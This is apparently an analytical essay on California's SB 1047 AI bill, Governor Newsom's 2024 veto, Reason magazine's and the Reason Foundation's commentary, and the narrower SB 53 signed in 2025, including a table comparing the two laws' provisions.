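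Removing hacking material from the training data might have a limited effect. Much of what makes a model good at hacking probably also makes it good at ordinary programming, so the model could still learn some hacking. Removing more material might make it worse at legitimate work, a trade-off that Ball criticised the bill for ignoring. Someone could also fine-tune the published model on the removed material.

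Under the bill's final text, such a precaution would have counted in a developer's favour but would not have settled whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The precaution might also have raised the standard for other companies, since a court could compare their protocols with those of developers of similar models.

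## The veto and what Reason said afterwards

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, a three-page letter to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He did not mention open-weight models, although the bill's effect on them was Reason's main concern. He also left out fine-tuning, the shutdown duty and the question of who should be responsible when a stranger misuses a model.

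### Newsom's reasons

Newsom's main objection was that SB 1047 regulated models by the cost and computing power of their training rather than by their "actual risks". He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. A model trained only on biological data, for instance, might help someone design a pathogen but cost far less than the bill's $100 million minimum, so the bill would not have covered it.

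Newsom also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. But the same model can perform both basic functions and dangerous ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't know whether a user will ask for a recipe or for help with a cyberattack, so there is some reason for a law meant to prevent disasters to regulate the model itself.

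Newsom wrote at the start of the letter that the bill would make developers put "certain safeguards and policies" in place. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz wrote that this mostly meant developers had to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That is a fair summary of the safety protocol, but the bill also required yearly audits and prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk.

Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned, without explaining how, that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement". He said more about evidence, arguing that regulation should follow an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of how their abilities were developing. As examples of the work he preferred, he cited the federal AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks and his own agencies'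 studies of threats to California's infrastructure.

Newsom supported regulating AI in his veto letter. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. He added that a California-only approach to catastrophic risk "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

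### How far Newsom agreed with Reason

Newsom and Reason's contributors both feared the bill would slow innovation. His interest in how people use AI is also fairly close to the Reason Foundation's view that responsibility belongs with whoever misuses a model. If the law regulated uses, a hospital that used a model to make medical decisions would have duties, while the developer that published the model might have none. This would remove much of the threat to open releases, although Newsom did not draw that conclusion.

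But Newsom's point about smaller models supports a broader law. A law that covered every potentially dangerous model, however cheap, would apply to start-ups and universities that SB 1047 left alone, many of which publish their models' weights. For Reason, such a law could have been worse than the bill Newsom vetoed.

Newsom vetoed the bill, as Reason wanted, but he and the magazine disagreed, most clearly about whether there was a problem at all. The Reason column published before the veto dismissed the bill's disasters as fictional and quoted Will Rinehart's view that any real danger was a matter for the federal government. Newsom wrote that he disagreed both with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and with those who denied California a role.

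### Greenhut's response to the veto

Reason appears to have published no response to the veto of SB 1047 that autumn. It did cover Newsom's veto of another Wiener bill, S.B. 961, on speed warnings in new cars, and wrote in the article's summary that he had rejected the bill "for all the wrong reasons".

The closest thing to a response was Greenhut's column *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen* in The American Spectator, a conservative magazine. Reason does not seem to have run a version of it, so its opinions are Greenhut's alone, though his author page at Reason confirms that he was a contributor there. The column is also strong evidence that Greenhut wrote Reason's article on lawmakers trying to outsmart AI. In it, he recalls quoting the Assembly member Jim Wood in "my newspaper column", and the same quotation appears in the R Street Institute copy of that article.

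Before the veto, Greenhut had asked who believed Newsom had the humility to listen to the bill's critics. Afterwards, he praised the governor for "sensibly" considering the effect on an important industry, though he doubted that a "regulation-crazy" state deserved credit for its free-spirited culture. Politico and The Washington Post had presented the veto largely as a victory for lobbyists. Greenhut accepted that technology companies and investors had won, but he thought the more important question was how a free society should treat new inventions.

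Greenhut took his main argument from Adam Thierer, a colleague at R Street, who wrote that regulation should address "real-world outputs and system performance" rather than a system's capabilities. He also quoted Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, who considered the real risks of AI to be deepfakes, government surveillance and foreign manipulation of public opinion.

Thierer's rule works well for harms that are frequent and limited. If a bank's model unfairly rejects loan applicants, a regulator can find the pattern and order the bank to correct it. The rule is much less useful for a weapon that kills thousands of people the first time someone uses it. To prevent that, a regulator would have to act on what a model could do in tests, so the law would again depend on capabilities.

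Greenhut thought Newsom "seemed to recognize these points". Newsom did share the preference for focusing on how AI is used, and Greenhut acknowledged Newsom's promise to keep looking for ways to regulate it. But the column omits Newsom's warning about small models and his rebuke to people who saw no problem to solve. Greenhut may not have minded their differences much, since he ended by saying everyone should be relieved by the veto "whatever Newsom's reasoning".

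### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to develop a policy for the largest models. Reason had quoted one of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, criticizing SB 1047. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

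The two measures compare as follows:

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Protocol, published with redactions | Published framework, for large developers |
| Safety incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
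| Release of a model | Prohibited if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed once the developer has published a transparency report |
| Full shutdown | Required for models the developer controlled | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required every year | Not required, but large developers must disclose the role of outside evaluators |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

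SB 53 dropped the provisions behind Reason's prediction about open models. It imposes no general duty on developers to take reasonable care that a model and its derivatives do not cause a disaster. If a developer publishes a model's weights and a stranger misuses them, that misuse does not by itself put the developer in breach of SB 53. An injured person could still sue for negligence under existing law.

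Wiener told Lawfare, a legal publication, that SB 1047 came out of conversations with people who feared that the public was relying on "non-binding pledges from AI labs". The remaining provisions of SB 53 address that fear fairly directly by requiring the largest companies to put their safety commitments in writing, where outsiders can compare them with what the companies do.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is hard to reconcile with his main reason for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It adds a test of company revenue, which also does not measure how people use a model, and it leaves out the small, specialised models he had warned about. The burden on developers may therefore have mattered more to him in 2024 than he suggested in his veto letter. He could reply that a rough threshold does less damage in a law based on disclosure, and that the reports would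 supply the evidence he had asked for. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office described the law as a set of "commonsense guardrails" that would help the state "both boost innovation and protect public safety".

The Reason Foundation largely approved of SB 53. Its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* called the law "a better first step" than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047. The foundation liked the law's reliance on disclosure because nobody had yet agreed on standards for dangerous behaviour in AI, and incident reports could show lawmakers which risks were real. This is consistent with the 2024 complaint that SB 1047 required developers to meet standards that did not exist.

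In 2024 the foundation's analysts had objected to a clause covering models with similar "capabilities" because it would bring in too many companies. Now the foundation feared that a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would bring in too few. It cited a rule of thumb that the efficiency of training methods doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after 32 months developers could match a model that took 10^26 operations with a quarter as many, and the new model would fall outside the law. Older and weaker models would still be covered. The California Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definition every year, but the foundation was unsure whether the legislature would act on them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the number itself, the kind of official discretion that opponents of the bill distrusted.

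The foundation also worried about paperwork, because large developers must send the state quarterly summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments even when nothing has changed. It warned in its commentary that the result could be "bureaucratic sludge" unless officials analyse the summaries and share what they learn.

The magazine was less welcoming. In autumn 2025 it published *California's Aggressive Regulations Put Burgeoning AI Industry at Risk*, with a subheading warning that strict or badly designed rules could slow useful AI in healthcare, education and public safety. It is apparently the same column as R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, which acknowledged that SB 53 imposed transparency requirements "rather than broad bans". The column objected that detailed public reports could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, and that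 compliance would be expensive. The first objection is new and reasonable, since a full account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. The objection about expense repeats a familiar complaint about SB 1047, although SB 53 imposes far fewer duties.

### From open models to national rules

By 2025, Reason's coverage focused more on the reach of state laws than on open models. Chau had raised this issue in 2024, as had *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'*, a Reason article from the middle of that year. The article mentions only "a new California bill" on AI, but this is very probably SB 1047, which would make it a fourth magazine article against the bill. The "Sacramento effect" is the tendency of companies to follow California's rules everywhere because making a separate version of a product for each state would cost too much. The writer thought AI was especially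 vulnerable because a company can keep its self-driving cars out of a state but usually cannot remove a large language model from one.

The writer mentioned one possible legal defence, the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden trade between states. Until a court did so, California would in effect be making federal policy.

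Jack Nicastro developed the argument in Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, published on 16 September 2025, about two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Congress had just considered a moratorium on states enforcing their own AI rules, but the Senate removed it from a federal budget bill hours before passing the bill. Some people saw the removal as a victory for federalism, the division of power between the states and Washington. Nicastro answered that federalism works best when the effects of a state's experiments stay inside the state. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told him that California's rules were like fumes escaping from a laboratory hood, and that once the fumes are out, "it's no longer an experiment".

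Nicastro did not mention SB 1047 or SB 53. Chilson's example was the California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, which he said forced companies across the country to re-engineer their products. The closest parallel to SB 1047 was New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill. Rinehart criticised it for adding "reasonableness standards" and record-keeping to safety protocols and independent audits. Reason's contributors had opposed much the same combination of duties in California. Other experts in the article feared that such laws would make the United States lose its lead over China.

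The spillover argument is strong for rules on how a company trains a model, because the company trains it once and then offers it everywhere. But the argument shows only that a state's law will affect other states, and a good safety rule would spread just as a bad one would. The experts Nicastro quoted all came from organisations that generally favour light regulation, and they largely assumed that California's rules would be bad.

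Newsom, by contrast, described SB 53 in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Reason Foundation's position was closer to his than to Nicastro's. It noted that New York's bill would cover some models that cost as little as $5 million to build, while the coverage of a Michigan bill depended only on spending, not computing power. If five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, developers would face different rules in each. The foundation thought SB 53 "may serve" as the common model until Congress acted, provided its reports proved useful.

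The magazine continued to run articles against state AI laws, including *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*. *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), by editor in chief Mangu-Ward, returned to the 2024 column's theme of political humility. Its subheading was "Certainly not Bernie Sanders on AI".
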